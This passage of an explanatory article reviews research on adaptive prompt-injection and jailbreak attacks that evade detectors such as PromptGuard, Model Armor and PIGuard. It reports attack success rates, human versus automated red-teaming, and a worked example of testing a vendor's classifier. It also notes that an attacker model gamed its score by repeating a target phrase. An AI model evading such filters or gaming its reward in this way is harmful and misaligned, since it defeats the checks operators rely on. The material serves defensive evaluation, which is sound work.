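| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel | Above 80% |
| | MELON | 95% |

The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The tests used different tasks, so the table isn't a ranking of the defences. The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on the attacker's task. The figure for MELON assumes that the attacker knew how the defence worked; attacks without that knowledge succeeded 76% of the time.

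Nasr and colleagues tested the detectors against prompt injection, not jailbreaks. They used AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks such as handling email and travel bookings, and the attacker planted text in the data the agent retrieved. After each attempt, the attacker's search received the detector's verdict and confidence score. The researchers describe the attack success rates against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor as above 90%, although their detailed results round to 90% for two of the three. These figures are for agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the rates for GPT-5 Mini were lower.

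| Detector | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded as often against PromptGuard as with no detector. Its success rate against Protect AI was higher, but that figure excludes some tasks in which the detector removed the data the attacker wanted. PIGuard gave the most protection, but with it the Gemini agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as it did without a detector.

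Many of the successful attack texts looked like a company's own procedures and weren't obviously harmful. Nasr and colleagues argue that flagging such texts would considerably raise a detector's false positive rate, especially when the texts are checked out of context.

The study shows that readable text can get past trained detectors, but it is weaker evidence about gradient-optimised strings. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient methods for text still unreliable, because small changes in wording can have large and unpredictable effects, and they generally recommend the other three families of attack. They used gradients only against RPO, where GCG succeeded 96% of the time and reinforcement learning 98%. They didn't test any of the four detectors against a gradient attack, and they didn't include a perplexity filter.

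### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues had results from both human attackers and automated search for 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded in every case, while the search succeeded in 69%. A developer who relied on the search alone would have missed weaknesses in about nine of the 29.

The comparison favours people because it counts a case as a success if any participant succeeded. Up to several hundred people tried each case, while the search ran only once per case. The search's results varied a lot between runs, so several runs would probably have raised its success rate. But the participants didn't know which defence they faced, or whether there was one.

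Comparing the search with individuals gives a closer result. Three participants attempted all 29 cases. The best succeeded in 75% of the cases, and the search did better than the other two. Nasr and colleagues caution that people put different amounts of effort into different cases. The results support using both methods, but they don't show that a typical person does better than the search.

### The dispute over realistic attackers

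Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with much more computation than most attackers have. They say their aim was to find out whether the defences work, not how hard they are to break. Security researchers normally assume that an attacker knows the design and has ample resources, so that a test measures the defence instead of the attacker's limits. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it would take more computation than anyone has, but not if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day.

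A stronger answer from their own results is that the search didn't need an extreme number of queries. When it succeeded against the Gemini agent, it took a median of 13 queries without a detector and between 21 and 46 with one, few enough for an attacker to make easily.

This objection applies better to the attacker's access. Someone who plants text in another person's email usually can't see the detector's score or what the agent did. They could practise on a copy of PromptGuard or Protect AI's detector, which are both public, but Model Armor is proprietary. Dozens of failed attempts on a live service might also lead the operator to close the account. The study therefore shows that a well-informed attacker can find attack texts that work, but it doesn't estimate how often attacks on a monitored service would succeed.

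Another objection is that the researchers tested the defences mostly one at a time, while real services often combine several. Nasr and colleagues reply that stacking filters doesn't solve the problem, and that their attacks still worked when they combined guardrails. They also tested each detector with MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist prompt injection. The search succeeded against MetaSecAlign 96% of the time without a detector, 95% with PromptGuard, 82% with Model Armor and 64% with PIGuard. Adding Model Armor or PIGuard therefore helped, but neither came close to stopping the attack.

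Nasr and colleagues' results are strong evidence against the 12 defences they tested, but they can't show that no defence works. The study didn't include Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, in which red-teamers found few serious vulnerabilities over many hours of testing. It also left out agents that settle on a plan before they read any untrusted text, because the attack would almost always have failed in the study's scenarios. Nasr and colleagues note that such agents can do fewer kinds of task.

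Filters can also be worth having if they stop only unsophisticated attacks. Nasr and colleagues call detectors a useful but limited part of a broader defence. Detectors vary greatly in how much they help, even against an attack that doesn't adapt. On the Gemini agent, PIGuard cut the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attack from 30% to 0%, while PromptGuard cut it only to 26% and Model Armor to 28%. An operator who wants a filter for this purpose has to test it on simple attacks and weigh the result against the number of ordinary tasks it disrupts.

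### Counting harmful answers

A filter can flag many prompts without preventing much harm, because the model might have refused them anyway or given a useless answer. Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 answers that an automated judge had labelled harmful and found that only three contained harmful information someone could act on. They therefore describe their detection rates as the share of attack prompts flagged, not the share of harmful answers prevented.

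Automated attacks can also exploit how they are scored. In one experiment, Nasr and colleagues rewarded an attacker model for making the target output a particular phrase. The attacker learned to repeat the phrase many times in its own text, which raised its score but revealed little about the defence, so the researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand.

The share of attempts that succeed can be misleading too. In the competition, 9.3% of submissions against an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without a detector and 23.8% with PromptGuard. PromptGuard probably didn't help the attackers. Shorter texts earned more points, so participants may have kept submitting shortened versions of texts that already worked. Counting the tasks on which an attacker succeeds at least once avoids this problem.

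A tester should run the attacks with and without the filter, have people check a sample of the answers, and report how many harmful answers the filter prevented. Attackers should be free to adapt to the filter, since the attacks that work best without it may not work best against it.

### A filter that fails the procedure

Suppose a vendor sells a small classifier trained on GCG attacks. It detects 990 of 1,000 GCG strings from 2023 and flags 1% of harmless English questions. (These numbers are invented.) A shop runs its customer assistant on an open-weight model and wants to know whether the classifier detects gradient-optimised inputs in general.

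The shop assumes that an attacker has the assistant's weights and a day of GPU time, can send 200 messages, and sees only whether the filter blocks them. Before testing, it decides that the filter must flag at most 0.5% of the shop's harmless messages and detect at least 80% of each family of gradient attacks.

The shop then runs the filter on 20,000 harmless messages from its own customers.

| Kind of message | Number | Flagged at the vendor's threshold | Flagged at a higher threshold |
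|---|---|---|---|
| English prose | 16,000 | 160 | 16 |
| Other languages | 2,000 | 120 | 24 |
| Code, links and order numbers | 2,000 | 320 | 60 |
| All | 20,000 | 600 (3%) | 100 (0.5%) |

At the vendor's threshold, the filter flags six times as many messages as the shop allows. Raising the threshold brings the number within the shop's limit and lowers detection of the old GCG strings only from 99% to 95%, so the filter is still an option.

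Next, the shop collects 500 harmless texts with about the same perplexity as the GCG strings, and the filter flags 42% of them. It flags 95% of the attacks, so it has learned something besides high perplexity, but it clearly still relies heavily on perplexity. The shop set no requirement for this test, so it continues.

The filter fails when the shop tests attack families that the vendor didn't use. It detects 91% of the strings from a newer gradient method that also produces gibberish, but only 6% of the fluent suffixes from a method that generates text from left to right, far below the required 80%. It detects 2% of persuasive jailbreaks, which the vendor never claimed it would cover.

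A combined score would have hidden the filter's failure on fluent suffixes and persuasive prompts. If the test had contained 900 old GCG strings, 50 fluent suffixes and 50 persuasive prompts, the filter would have detected 855 of the strings, 3 of the suffixes and 1 of the prompts, or 86% overall.

The shop can stop here without paying for an adaptive attack. *Breaking the Assumptions* argues that robustness against adaptive attacks doesn't excuse a defence that fails against publicly available ones. The vendor could still claim that the classifier detects gibberish suffixes at a low false positive rate. To test that claim, the shop would have to let an attacker search for gibberish that the classifier misses, then count how many harmful answers the assistant gives with and without the filter.
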